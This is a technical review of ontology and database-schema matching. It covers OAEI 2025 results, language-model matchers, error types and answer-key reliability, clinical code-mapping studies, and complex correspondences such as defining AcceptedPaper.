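For the Multifarm track, translators put the seven conference ontologies into 12 other languages. Systems then match, for example, an Arabic version of one ontology with a Czech version of another. LogMap's precision stayed high at 0.87, but its recall was 0.10. LSMatch-Multilingual had the highest F1, 0.44, with a recall of 0.30. Matcha took almost seven hours and reached 0.26.

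These results are a poor measure of what language models can do, because neither Agent-OM nor LogMap-LLM took part. Agent-OM entered a smaller multilingual track on archaeology, where it had the highest average F1, 0.33. It was also the only system to find a correct match between the French and Italian vocabularies. Its precision on that pair was 0.20 and its recall 0.25, which would be consistent with five proposed matches, one of them correct, and an answer key of four. Answer keys in the related digital humanities track are also short. One has six correspondences, so a single match changes recall by 17 percentage points.

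### Names, structure and background knowledge

The pharmacogenomics track gives the clearest evidence of how much a system can depend on names. Each item to match is a statement that links drugs, genetic factors and effects, for instance that codeine does not work as expected in patients with a certain version of the gene CYP2D6. The items have no names, so a system can match two of them only by comparing the drugs, genetic factors and effects they link.

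No developer registered for this track, and the organisers tested several systems themselves. LogMap matched none of the statements until the organisers added names to them. When they then changed the drugs, genes and effects attached to the named statements, LogMap's answers stayed the same, so they concluded that it was using only the names. Matcha could match a pair of unnamed statements, but it ran out of memory on the full tasks, the largest of which has about 50,000 statements.

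This is a serious weakness in dealing with semantic drift. The conference ontologies ekaw and cmt represent an accepted paper differently, and a system that reads only names can't detect that. The finding applies to these versions of LogMap. It does not show that language-model systems behave the same way, and many of those also read parent classes or neighbouring terms.

Results on one kind of data also transfer badly to another. A system called TIM had the best score on the fan wiki classes, 0.95, but averaged 0.09 on the digital humanities vocabularies.

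Some matches require knowledge that is in neither the names nor the nearby terms. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) tests two versions of the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B on "upper" ontologies used in defence, which define very general categories such as object and event. One of these ontologies treats an individual as its whole life, extended through time, so the right match in another, BFO, was the class "history", which belongs with processes rather than objects. Neither version chose it, though both did well on the easy matches. They answered 6 and 7 of 12 correctly, which is too few questions to rank them.

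### When the answer key is in doubt

Every score is calculated on the assumption that the key is right. The crowd-sourced version of the conference key helps check this by giving the share of a group who agreed with each original match. OAEI (2025) describes two ways of using it. In "discrete" scoring, a match counts only if at least half the group accepted it. In "continuous" scoring, missing a match lowers the score more if more people agreed on it. If 85% accept a match and a system gives it a confidence of 0.40, the result counts as 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34 of a correct answer and 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 of a missed one.

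The published scores show roughly how often the group disagreed with the experts. LSMatch's precision is 0.88 under both the original key and discrete scoring, so its number of correct answers did not change. Its recall rises from 0.42 to 0.53, so the key must have shrunk to about 0.42/0.53, or 79%, of its original length. The scores of ALIN, Agent-OM, MDMapper and LogMapLt imply nearly the same figure. A majority of the group therefore rejected about one in five of the matches that experts had listed as correct.

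Those contested matches also accounted for much of the difference between systems. The best F1 was 0.11 higher than the worst under the original key, but only 0.04 higher under discrete scoring. A lead of a few hundredths on this track may reflect only whose interpretation of "reviewer" or "participant" a system's output happened to agree with, though the smaller gap doesn't prove that the group was right and the experts wrong.

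The group could only vote on matches that the experts had already listed, so the exercise could not reveal missing ones. When a system finds a missing match, its precision falls because the match is counted as an error. The organisers of the wiki track know that their key is incomplete, so they penalise a match only when the key gives a different partner for one of the two terms. That is fairer, but it leaves a match unchecked when the key has no partner for either term.

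A language model could also have read the answers in training, because most of the tracks use only public answer keys and the anatomy data has been in use since 2007. Lushnei and colleagues found no sign that Gemini had memorised one biomedical key by its identifiers, but they tested only one task, and the campaign did not test whether models had seen the answers. The conference and Multifarm tracks keep some keys private, but this offers only partial protection because the ontologies are public, as is an older key for the conference ontologies.

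Public answer keys could make the scores too high, but the scores could also be too low because the language-model entries of 2025 used models far behind the best of late 2026. The campaign's results are therefore better evidence of which tasks are hard than of what language models can now do.

### Database schemas

Database column matching has its own benchmarks, with some results from newer models. A common measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of source columns for which the system's first choice is right.

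*Correspondences as Decisions* (Li and Zhang, 2026) compares eight methods on 561 pairs of tables from six collections. Tables in the Magellan collection have four to nine columns, and even COMA, a 2002 method without a language model, got every first choice right. The GDC collection is much harder because the methods have to match each table of cancer data to a standard with 736 columns. COMA's top-1 accuracy there was 48%. Magneto, which has a language model write out scores for a list of candidates, reached 66%, and Li and Zhang's own system, JevNexus, reached 73%.

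JevNexus obtains a separate probability for each pair, much as GenOM does, and combines it with evidence from the columns' names and values. Averaged over the six collections, JevNexus and Magneto were about equally accurate, at 91% and 90%, but JevNexus took 16 seconds per pair of tables, compared with 123 for Magneto. Both used models with about 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. On GDC, 17% of the correct pairs were missing from the list of 20 candidates, so a stronger judge would not have fixed every error there. Across all six collections, 2% were missing.

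Whole databases are harder to match than single tables. In *LLMATCH*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested their method with GPT-4o mini. F1 was between 0.83 and 0.97 on four pairs of single tables, but between 0.30 and 0.37 on five medical databases matched to OMOP, a standard layout for patient records. The version of OMOP they used has 39 tables and 432 columns. COMA scored up to 0.91 on the single tables but no more than 0.13 on the medical databases.

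One of those databases is MIMIC-III, which holds intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. In *SCHEMORA*, Gungor, Paulsen and Kang (2025) used GPT-4.1 to match it to a smaller version of OMOP. Their system's first choice was right for 54% of columns, compared with a reported 62% for an earlier system, Matchmaker. The right answer was among its first five choices for 80% of columns. When they skipped the search for candidates and put the whole target schema in the prompt, the first choice was right for 24%.

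Some of the errors behind these figures are nearly correct. OMOP repeats the column visit_occurrence_id in several tables. SCHEMORA matched the admission number in MIMIC's patient transfers table to that column in the visits table, but the answer key uses the one in the visit details table. Gungor and colleagues note that such cases are hard for a human reviewer too. They also found that an earlier study of another OMOP benchmark, Synthea, had dropped every column with more than one correct target. This left only 11 of 38 columns, so a single lucky guess could raise the score by 9 percentage points.

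*ConStruM* (Chen, Zhang and Jagadish, 2026) tests matching on columns that are easy to confuse. The test uses questions from two long-running American surveys, one on retirement and one on household income. Each question is worded almost the same as another in the same survey. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, was given three kinds of information and had to find the same question in a later year.

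| Information given to GPT-5.4 | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the column and its candidates | 51.6% |
| Both complete schemas | 84.3% |
| Selected context: summaries of the surrounding sections and notes on how similar columns differ | 95.4% |

Unlike in the SCHEMORA test, supplying the whole schema helped a great deal here. The model was newer, but the task also differed in that the surrounding questions were often the only clue to what a question meant. Selecting the context still worked better than supplying everything, with 96% accuracy compared with 83% for the full schemas when the list of candidates was the same.

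How much selected context helped depended on both the model and the task. On the retirement survey, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 54% to 100%, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's only from 41% to 49%. When Chen and colleagues added the same kind of context to their reconstruction of Matchmaker, running on GPT-4.1, the system got 96 of 155 MIMIC columns right, up from 95.

The survey test required a choice for every column and included only questions that had a counterpart in the later year. The expert who matched MIMIC-III to OMOP had to mark some columns as having no counterpart. A model that always picks the nearest column would not be penalized for doing so on the survey test, but it would give each of those MIMIC columns a false match.

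## The kinds of mapping error

Precision counts all wrong matches equally. Matching the chair of a conference to a piece of furniture lowers a system's score as much as matching it to someone who chairs a single session. Anyone reading the output would notice the first error but might well miss the second. The number of errors is therefore a poor measure of the harm they will do, and several groups of researchers have sorted them by type.

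### Six types of error

Qiang, Taylor and colleagues (2024) proposed a classification in *OAEI-LLM*, which Qiang and colleagues then used to build the OAEI-LLM-T dataset. In their running example, the answer key pairs the source term Chair with Chairman.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the model | The key has a match, and the system proposes nothing for either term | Chair is left without a match |
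| Missing from the reference | The system proposes a match, and the key has nothing for either term | Chair is matched to Chairman, but the key lists neither |
| Too broad ("align-up") | The proposed term includes the right one | Chair is matched to ConferenceRole |
| Too narrow ("align-down") | The proposed term is a subclass of the right one | Chair is matched to SessionChair |
| False | The proposed term is irrelevant | Chair is matched to ConferenceFurniture |
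| Disputed | The proposed term differs from the key's, but someone could defend it | Chair is matched to ConferenceChair |

A program can find errors of the first two types by comparing the system's alignment with the key, though a match missing from the key may still be correct if the key is incomplete. The other four types arise when the system and the key match the same term to different partners, and telling them apart requires a judgement about meaning. Qiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to choose among the four types, giving it the proposed label, the key's label and the subject area, such as "research conference".

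The errors came from Agent-OM, which the researchers ran with ten models on seven OAEI datasets covering anatomy, conferences, food, biodiversity, materials science, digital humanities and general knowledge. Four of the models were commercial (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku), and six were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o matched Chair to Chairman, Llama-3-8B matched it to ConferenceChair, and GPT-4o mini found no match.

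All ten models date from 2024, so their ranking is now only of historical interest. A model's typical errors could also change from one version to the next. On the anatomy data, Llama-3-8B tended to leave out matches that were in the key, while Llama-3.1-8B tended to add matches that were not. The classification remains more useful than the results because it applies to any matching system.

### Most wrong matches were related terms

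Where the models' matches differed from the anatomy key, Qiang and colleagues found that very few were plainly false. Most were disputed or too narrow, and a few were too broad.

The test's design partly explains this result. Agent-OM gives the model only the three most similar candidates, so the model seldom sees absurd ones. The researchers also told GPT-4o to count any label "relevant" to the right one as a disputed match. A neighbouring bone might qualify, even though it would be the wrong match. The share of disputed matches is therefore a poor estimate of how often the key was wrong. GPT-4o was also judging some of its own mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out bias.

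A later study, *Benchmarking Resource-Efficient LLMs for Research Topic Ontology Generation in the Biomedical Field* (2026), found a similar pattern without retrieval. It tested small models trained to classify pairs of topics from MeSH, the subject headings used to index medical literature. The models had little trouble recognising unrelated topics but had difficulty telling equivalent topics from broader or narrower ones. One model labelled 23 broader or narrower pairs as equivalent and made the reverse error on 23 equivalent pairs. Many of these pairs have similar names, such as "tretinoin" and the closely related drug "alitretinoin", which MeSH treats as narrower.

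Matching names of people, places and works gives a different result. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) describes a system that links names in historical texts to entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Of 100 answers marked wrong against the answer key, 59 were false, 23 were related to the right entry and 18 were in fact correct. A related answer might link the hero Odysseus to the *Odyssey*. The false answers included names that the system wrongly classified as having no Wikidata entry. Names may also produce more false matches because two people can share a name and have nothing else in common.

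### Error counts from clinical data

Studies of medical data show how much the mix of errors depends on the task. In *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues (2026) asked language models to reproduce experts' choices in 46 plans for studies of drugs and diseases. One task was to list the medical codes for the drugs and outcomes in each study. The table combines the results for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-4o with two kinds of prompt.

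| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Matched the experts' code | 113 |
| Left out a code that the experts used | 268 |
| Gave a code from a different coding system | 62 |
| Gave a valid code for something unrelated | 18 |
| Gave a code that was too broad | 9 |
| Gave a malformed or non-existent code | 5 |
| Other | 2 |
| Total | 477 |

By this count, 364 of 477 mappings failed, or 76%. But nearly all the 62 codes from a different system were counted as failures because of how the mappings were scored. The models gave codes from SNOMED CT or from RxNorm, a vocabulary of drugs, while the experts' plans used OMOP's own numbers for the same kinds of concept. A code could therefore refer to the right disease and still not match. If all 62 were right, the models' success rate would rise from 24% to 37%, but this is an upper limit because some of those codes may have been wrong in their own system too.

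The models made the 268 omissions without having seen the study plans. They worked only from a title and their own earlier answers, so an expert with the same information might also have left out many of the codes. The count therefore reflects how well the models could guess a study's design as well as how well they could translate it.

Among the remaining errors, unrelated codes were twice as common as codes that were too broad. This is the reverse of the pattern expected from the anatomy data, probably because the models had to produce codes from memory. A medical code is a short string, and one wrong character can turn it into a valid code for another disease. A system that looks up candidates first is less likely to make this mistake.

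Results from mapping laboratory test names support that explanation. *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability* (Wu, Huang et al., 2026) presents LabBridge, a system that assigns codes from LOINC, an international vocabulary for laboratory tests. On test names from a hospital in Guangdong, LabBridge with GPT-4o chose the right code for 88%. Without the step that retrieves candidate codes, it was right for 30%.

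*Enabling interoperability across disparate health data sources using Large Language Models* (Ozonze, Okonor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots match fields. Between January and April 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each matched 287 fields from four health data layouts, including OMOP, to FHIR, a standard for exchanging patient records. Each chatbot did this three times, and 314 of the 2,583 matches (12%) were wrong. This error rate is far lower than in the study of drug codes, but the task was easier because the chatbots had the full list of target fields and every source field had a valid match.

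Observations, which include laboratory results and vital signs, accounted for 44% of the errors, and demographic fields for only 8%. These are shares of all errors, not error rates, so they depend partly on how many fields each group contained. Ozonze and colleagues say observations are hard to map because hospitals store them in many structures and at many levels of detail.

They also sorted the errors by cause. Confusion between related concepts accounted for 42%, differences in hierarchy for 28%, ambiguous terms for 18% and inconsistent names for 12%. *Semantic Alignment of Multilingual Knowledge Graphs via Contextualized Vector Projections* (2026) gives the same four percentages, in the same order, for its own error categories when matching English and French ontologies. Its 42% were confusions between near-synonyms such as "college" and "university". Such different data would be very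 unlikely to produce identical shares, so neither breakdown deserves much weight. The counts of errors in each group of fields are better evidence.

### Minor and major errors

Wu and colleagues classified LabBridge's errors by severity. An error was minor if the code had the right substance but a clinically similar type of sample, such as plasma instead of whole blood. It was major if the code had the wrong substance or a fundamentally different sample, such as urine instead of blood.

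The best version of the system chose the right code for 90% of tests in both the Guangdong data and an American dataset. Wu and colleagues conclude that the great majority of errors were minor, but the rates in their article don't establish this. For the three best models, major errors affected "below 9%" of the American tests and "below 12%" of the Chinese tests. Their total error rates were 10 to 11% and 10 to 13%, so most of the errors could have been major.

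Minor errors may also affect more patients than their name suggests. In the Guangdong data, accuracy was 85% on the tests that hospitals run most often and 93% on the least common ones. Wu and colleagues explain that a common test such as potassium often has separate codes for serum, plasma and whole blood, while a rarer test is more distinctive.

The type of sample matters more for some tests than for others. Oxygen levels, for example, are much higher in arterial blood than in venous blood, so someone who confused the two could mistake a normal reading for a dangerous one. A fixed list of which differences are minor and which are major can't cover every such case.

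### Which errors are hardest to notice

A malformed code is the easiest error to catch, because software can check whether the code exists. LabBridge checks every answer this way, but removing the check lowered accuracy by no more than three percentage points, and nearly all of the system's wrong answers were real codes.

An omission is easy to spot when every source field must have a match, because the unmatched field is left over. It is much harder to spot in a concept set, the list of codes that defines a condition for a study. Every code in the set may be correct, with nothing to show that others are missing. A reviewer has to know the condition well enough to notice the gap, or search for missing codes independently.

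Readers can usually spot false matches, but similar wording can hide them. *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026) examines 85 invalid links that a model proposed between ontologies. The most common problem was a shared word with different meanings. For example, the model linked the machine-learning terms "Training" and "Optimization" to microscopy laboratory procedures with similar names. The two versions of Qwen tested in *Consistency Is Not Coherence* made a comparable mistake with very general categories, matching a class of happenings that take time and have participants to a class of instants that have no duration.

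Near-misses are even harder to detect, because both a reader and a test on real data can miss them. One error that Ozonze and colleagues describe matched the date of a procedure to the field for its end date. Both fields hold the same date when an operation starts and finishes on the same day, so a test on a few ordinary records would not reveal the error. It would appear only in procedures that run past one day.

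A near-miss can also be much closer in wording than in meaning. In *Ontology- and LLM-based data harmonization for federated learning in healthcare*, Kokash, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to match descriptions of pregnancy outcomes to standard terms. One record gave the Apgar score, a rating of a newborn's condition from 0 to 10, taken one minute after birth. The model accepted "10 min APGAR score of 1" as a match, which turns a routine measurement into a report that the baby was in a critical state ten minutes after birth. The model also accepted "acquired laryngomalacia" for "congenital laryngomalacia", a weakness of the larynx present at birth. This distinction matters a great deal because the data was for research on how drugs taken in pregnancy affect babies.

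A nearly correct match can therefore do more harm than an absurd one. Suppose an organiser asks an AI system to send the confidential budget to the conference chair. If the system has matched Chair to ConferenceFurniture, the request fails because there is no email address. But if the match is to SessionChair, the budget goes to twenty session chairs without a delivery error. Nobody has a reason to correct the alignment, so the next request will go to the wrong people too.

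This argument depends on someone reviewing the output or on absurd matches causing a failure. In a system that runs unattended and never fails, an absurd match could last as long as a near-miss and do more damage each time. The error studies support the argument only indirectly, because they counted mistakes without measuring how many of each type a reviewer would catch.

Running the same task several times exposes some errors. When ChatGPT matched fields from Sentinel, a layout used for monitoring drug safety, it found the correct match at least once in three attempts for 90% of fields, but in all three for only 23%. Comparing the attempts would have revealed most of its mistakes. DeepSeek was more consistent on OMOP, finding the correct match at least once for 82% of fields and in all three attempts for 73%. It was wrong every time for the other 18%, and repetition would not have exposed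 those errors if it gave the same wrong answer each time.

The amount of checking a system does before it answers may also help identify wrong matches. In *Schema Matching on Graph*, Jeon, Suh and Cho (2026) had GPT-4o mini judge whether 2,563 pairs of medical data fields matched by following links in Wikidata. The model followed an average of 1.6 links before accepting a wrong pair and 2.5 before accepting a correct one. Reviewers could start with the matches based on the fewest links, but the model accepted only 16 wrong pairs, which is too few to establish a rule.

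### When a broader term does no harm

Kokash and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to accept a target term if it meant the same as the record or something more general, and to reject anything more specific. A physician then reviewed 1,401 pairs and agreed with the model on 92% of them. The physician rejected 98 pairs that the model had accepted. In 57 of these the target was too narrow, although the prompt had ruled that out, and only 27 involved a different disease.

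The rule makes sense for translating a record. A patient with a short third toe also has a short toe, so the broader term loses a detail but is still accurate. A narrower term adds information that the record does not support, as when GPT-4o accepted "respiratory infections" for a record that contained only "respiratory".

Mapping errors affect requests differently. Using the broader term Paper sent registration forms to rejected authors. A narrower class, such as papers accepted for a talk, would reach only accepted authors but miss some of them. The sender can easily follow up with people left out of an invitation, but can't take back a confidential message that went to too many people.

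*Automatic genetic phenotype normalization from dysmorphology physical examinations* reports on a 2023 competition in which systems had to match doctors' notes from physical examinations to terms in HPO, a vocabulary of physical abnormalities. The winning system used GPT-4. In 21 of the 105 errors that the organisers examined, it had chosen a broader term than the clinicians had, such as "short toe" instead of "short third toe". The organisers considered these choices "acceptable in certain use cases". A count of patients with any foot abnormality would be the same with either term, but a geneticist comparing disorders that affect different toes would need the more specific one.

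A broader term is harmless as long as no later question depends on the detail it leaves out. This is easier to ensure in a single study with a fixed plan than in a shared database, where researchers may ask questions nobody foresaw when the terms were chosen.

### Right answers marked wrong

Some answers that these studies count as errors are correct. *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents* (Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four language models could find each clinical expression in notes from a Thai hospital and link it to a SNOMED CT concept. One expression was NIHSS, a stroke severity scale. SNOMED CT has two concepts for it, one among assessment scales and one among things a doctor can observe. The answer key could contain only one of them, so a model that chose the other got no credit.

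In another case, a note said the patient could not sleep. A model chose "insomnia", but the answer key had the symptom "cannot sleep". The researchers therefore calculated a second score that gives credit for closely related concepts in SNOMED CT's hierarchy.

| Model | F1, exact concept only | F1, related concepts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 53.1% |
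| MedGemma | 34.0% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 26.8% | 41.7% |

All four models gained 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini's lead over GPT-4.1 shrank from 6 points to 1.5, which means that much of the original gap came from how often each model found the annotators' exact choice. The crowd-sourced key for the conference ontologies similarly narrowed the gap between the best and worst systems.

But the second score can be too generous. A patient who says she cannot sleep may have had one bad night, while insomnia can be a diagnosis. The difference might not matter to a doctor reading her notes, but it would matter in a study of how many people have insomnia. The gain of 10 to 15 points measures how many wrong answers were close to the key, but not how many would have been acceptable for a particular use.

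Answer keys also contain ordinary mistakes. When the organisers of the 2023 competition reviewed the winner's 105 errors, they found that 20 were mistakes in their own key and another 12 involved terms their annotators had applied inconsistently, so the key was wrong or questionable in 30% of the cases. In the study of historical names, most of the 18 correct answers had been marked wrong because the key listed no Wikidata entry for the name. *It's All About the Confidence* attributes this to changes in Wikidata since the annotators made the key.

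Even careful annotators may disagree on fine distinctions. Two clinical graduate students independently chose LOINC codes for the answer key used to test LabBridge and agreed on only 63.4% of them. Most disagreements concerned the type of sample, such as serum or plasma, and a senior physician made the final choice. Many of the errors that Wu and colleagues call minor would therefore involve the same distinctions their annotators disagreed on.

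High agreement between experts doesn't guarantee a good key either. The two experts who prepared the key for the drug studies agreed completely, but they were copying codes from existing study plans, so their agreement shows that they copied accurately. Another expert designing the same study might have chosen a different list of codes, and a model that proposed that list would have scored badly.

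## When the target has no term with the same meaning

Most matching systems look only for equivalent terms. When the target has none, such a system must either leave the source term unmatched or record a similar term as equivalent. The second option causes semantic drift in every request that depends on the difference between the two terms.

A broader target term lets in too much, as with the registration forms, and a narrower one leaves things out. An overlapping term does both. Suppose a shop wants to discount its 100 items of garden furniture, 40 of which are chairs. The wholesaler's catalogue has no garden category, but its chair category has 160 items, including those 40. If the translation treats the two categories as equivalent, 120 office and dining chairs are discounted by mistake, and 60 garden tables and benches get no discount. Precision is 0.25 and recall is 0.4.

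False equivalences also spread. If AcceptedPaper is marked as equivalent to Paper, and Paper as equivalent to Submission in a third database, software will infer that AcceptedPaper is equivalent to Submission, although nobody compared the two.

Recording the true relation prevents this, but it limits how software can use the match. Software can safely copy an accepted paper into the second database as a Paper, but it can't copy a Paper into the first as an accepted paper. It can do even less when two terms only overlap, because it can't infer from the fact that some garden furniture consists of chairs whether a particular item is a chair.

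### Building the missing term

The second conference database has no class AcceptedPaper, but it holds enough information to define one. A property, hasDecision, links each Paper to a decision that is either an Acceptance or a Rejection. The expression ∃hasDecision.Acceptance stands for everything that has at least one decision of the type Acceptance. Other things besides papers might have such decisions, for example proposals for workshops, so the definition keeps only what is also a Paper. The symbol ⊓ means "and":

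$$\text{AcceptedPaper} \equiv \text{Paper} \sqcap \exists\,\text{hasDecision}.\text{Acceptance}$$

Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues use this formula as their example of a complex correspondence, in which a term equals a logical combination of several terms in the other ontology. With this formula, the organiser's request selects the right 50 papers.

The formula depends on the data as well as the schema. If someone has yet to enter five of the acceptances, it selects 45 papers. If the conference rejected a paper and then accepted it on appeal, and the database keeps both decisions, the paper counts as both accepted and rejected. The mapping would then need the date of each decision to use the latest one. The two databases must also use the same definition of acceptance.

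RejectedPaper needs its own formula, with Rejection in place of Acceptance. Defining it as every paper without an acceptance would be simpler, but would also include papers the reviewers have not yet decided on.

If the second database recorded only titles and authors, no general rule could identify the accepted papers. Someone could still list the 50 titles, but they would need another source to know which papers the conference accepted.

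### Product catalogues with few exact matches

The OAEI added a track on relations beyond equivalence in 2025. According to OAEI's *BeyondEquivalence*, the track reflects how real ontologies may differ in structure, granularity and perspective. Systems have to recognise five relations: equivalence, broader, narrower, overlap and disjointness.

Half of the track's ten datasets pair classifications that companies use for buying and selling. GPC covers retail goods, UNSPSC is a United Nations code for procurement, ETIM covers technical products such as electrical equipment, and eClass covers industrial goods. The table shows the number of relations in each answer key. The last column is the number of equivalences divided by the number of classes in the first-named classification, which is the largest share of those classes that could have an equivalent.

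| Pair | Equivalent | Broader or narrower | Overlapping | Classes with an equivalent, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETIM and eClass | 2,371 | 1,016 | 291 | 82% |
| GPC and UNSPSC | 255 | 1,627 | 17,738 | 22% |
| eClass and GPC | 251 | 1,630 | 11,014 | 7% |
| GPC (larger version) and UNSPSC | 381 | 4,599 | 23,600 | 7% |
| eClass and UNSPSC | 329 | 1,884 | 55,573 | 4% |

eClass and UNSPSC have 169 overlaps for every equivalence. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because one class can overlap with dozens of others but will rarely have more than one equivalent. The last column is a fairer guide. It shows that in four of the five pairs, more than three-quarters of the classes have no equivalent.

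Conventional scoring gives no credit for a match that is nearly right, so the organisers also used a measure called isAmong. It replaces each match with the set of classes that lie beneath it in the hierarchy, then compares the system's set with the key's. Suppose the key matches a source class to Chairs, which covers four classes, and a system matches it to Furniture, which covers those four and six others:

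$$\text{precision} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.4 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{4}{4} = 1 \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 1}{0.4 + 1} \approx 0.57$$

Conventional scoring would give this match zero. The final isAmong score averages such results over the classes of both ontologies.

Even with partial credit, the best system on the product classifications, MDMapper, averaged 12.7%. It scored 39.5% on ETIM and eClass, the one pair with many equivalents, and averaged 6% on the other four pairs. Under conventional scoring, MDMapper found about one in a thousand of the relations between eClass and UNSPSC. Scores were higher on the other five datasets, which include groceries, diseases and web directories. LogMap had the best isAmong average on those, 31%.

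The isAmong score can also be too high, because it gives credit for finding the right part of the hierarchy even if the system names the wrong relation. Calling a broader term equivalent is one such error, and it caused the registration forms to be sent out.

Only five systems took part: Matcha, MDMapper and three versions of LogMap. In *MDMapper Results for OAEI 2025*, Liu, Hansen and Grode describe MDMapper as tailored to product data and designed to find equivalence and other relations, so a mismatch between tool and task is unlikely to explain its low score. Agent-OM and LogMap-LLM did not enter, so the results are weak evidence about what large language models could do on this data. OAEI lists the track again for 2026.

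### Can language models tell the relations apart?

Language models do fairly well at identifying how two given terms are related. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generating Research Topic Ontologies* (2025) tested whether models with extra training on such pairs could label each pair of research topics as broader, narrower, the same or none of these. Average F1 for the four labels ranged from 88% to 94%. "The same" was the hardest label, with a precision of 87%, so about one in eight pairs that the models labeled the same were not. The paper attributes this to thesauri applying the label inconsistently.

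Finding the right broader term in a whole ontology is much harder. In their AgentMap experiments, Song and colleagues saw this on the drug task and three others. Given five candidates, GPT-4.1-mini found 94% of the equivalents and 13% of the broader terms in anatomy, 94% and 36% for diseases, and 71% and 9% for food. AgentMap's search up the hierarchy raised the figures for broader terms to 35%, 51% and 17%.

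Prompting the model to reason step by step helped when it was also given the candidates' parents and children. In anatomy, this raised the share of broader terms found from 22% to 32%. A larger model helped less. With the full AgentMap method, Qwen2.5-72B found 32%, the same as Qwen2.5-32B.

These figures probably understate how often the model's answer was true. The researchers deleted the equivalent term from the target, and the benchmark accepts only that term's direct parent. A grandparent counts as wrong, although it is also a broader term. Choosing the grandparent loses more detail than necessary but is less harmful than claiming a false equivalence, and the published scores don't separate the two.

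In the small test of defence ontologies in *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, the two models could also answer that no target fitted. Each answered only one of the four questions about BFO correctly. The paper concludes that a language model is useful for proposing candidates but poor at settling disagreements between such ontologies, though the test has too few questions to establish that. None of these three tests required a model to recognise an overlap, which is the most common relation in most of the product data.

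### Finding complex correspondences automatically

Someone who knows both conference schemas can write the formula for AcceptedPaper in a minute, but matching software has rarely managed it. The OAEI's complex-matching track tests whether systems can produce such formulas. In 2025, Matcha was the only entrant for the conference ontologies without instance data, and none of its complex correspondences were correct.

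All of Matcha's formulas combined terms with "and", and some joined a class directly to a property, which the track's notation does not allow. In the running example, such a formula would be "Paper and hasDecision". It has two of the right terms but leaves out which decision the paper must have.

For the track's other tasks, the organisers based partial credit on how many edits would turn a system's formula into the expected one. They scored each formula both as a graph and as a tree. Matcha's output for one pair of conference ontologies scored 0.59 as a graph and 0 as a tree, so the ranking of systems depends heavily on the choice of measure. CMatch, which uses a language model, scored 0.28 on both measures when matching cmt to ekaw. CANARD, whose results dated from 2020, scored 0.30 on both.

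Edit counts are an unreliable measure of how much a formula's meaning changes. Replacing Acceptance with Rejection in the formula is a single edit, but it selects rejected papers instead of accepted ones.

Older methods struggle here because the similarity between terms doesn't show how to combine them. Sousa, Lima and Trojahn (2026), in *Improving LLM-based Ontology Matching with fine-tuning on synthetic data*, give the example of a field FullName that corresponds to FirstName and LastName. Embeddings can show that all three are related, but not that a program must join the two names in a particular order. *Complex Ontology Matching with Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) adds embeddings to CANARD, but CANARD can still find only formulas that fit a few fixed structures.

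Sousa and colleagues therefore had language models write the formulas directly. They tested six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on five datasets from the track. To test the models' ability separately from search quality, they selected the relevant parts of each ontology by hand, so every term the model needed was in the prompt. The best model on the conference data, Qwen3-14B, reached an F1 of 0.55 for simple correspondences and 0.24 for complex ones. Its F1 for complex correspondences on the other datasets ranged from 0.07 to 0.28.

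They also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on invented examples. Inventing two ontologies to fit a given alignment is easier than finding the alignment between two ontologies, so a program generated random formulas with blanks, and a language model filled in the names and then wrote ontologies to match. Of the 6,650 examples, 2,000 had no correspondences, to teach the model when to propose nothing. Training raised the model's score for simple correspondences on the conference data from 0.14 to 0.33, but its score for complex ones fell from 0.03 to zero because it now produced only one-to-one matches.

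Choosing the relevant terms beforehand may matter as much as the model. *Complex Ontology Alignment using LLMs*, by Barua, Amini and colleagues, reports that earlier prompting experiments were promising when the ontologies consisted of small, self-contained modules and failed otherwise. Another approach is to give the model a pattern to fill in. The AcceptedPaper formula belongs to a known type, "Class by Attribute Type". Zamazal's *Towards Pattern-based Complex Ontology Matching using SPARQL and LLM* uses ready-made database queries to look for each type.

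Many terms in medical ontologies fit such patterns. The term "enlarged heart", for instance, combines "heart" from an anatomy ontology with "increased size" from an ontology of traits. *CMOMgen* (Silva, Faria and Pesquita, 2025) uses a language model guided by patterns to build definitions from several ontologies at once. OAEI uses such definitions as a test in its complex track. Matcha, the only system with results on that test in 2025, scored between 0.47 and 0.55 on the graph measure.

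All the language models with published scores here are small by late-2026 standards. A stronger model might well write the AcceptedPaper formula without help, but it would still need a target that records the decision.

### Losses that no matcher can repair

In *Bridging openEHR and OMOP*, Kohler, Boscá and colleagues (2026) measured how often a target lacks what a translation needs. They translated 198 openEHR archetypes into OMOP. OpenEHR is a standard for patient records, and each of its archetypes is a detailed model of one clinical idea, such as a diagnosis or a blood pressure reading. Experts chose the target codes by hand, so a better matching system would not have avoided most of the losses.

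Of the 291 codes that identify what a record is about, 25 (8.6%) had no counterpart in OMOP, so the experts entered 0, which means "no matching concept". The same was true of 20 of the 283 answer options in the archetypes' scales and lists. These counts exclude cases where the experts used a broader code. For example, openEHR divides class III of a widely used four-class heart failure scale into IIIa and IIIb. OMOP has only class III, so both became III, and later queries can't distinguish them.

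Differences in structure caused far more trouble. An openEHR diagnosis has 16 elements, but OMOP's table of conditions has fields for only four of them: the name, start date, end date and status. Ten others, including severity and the affected part of the body, have to become separate observations, and the comment becomes a note. OMOP has no place to record when a clinician first recognised the condition.

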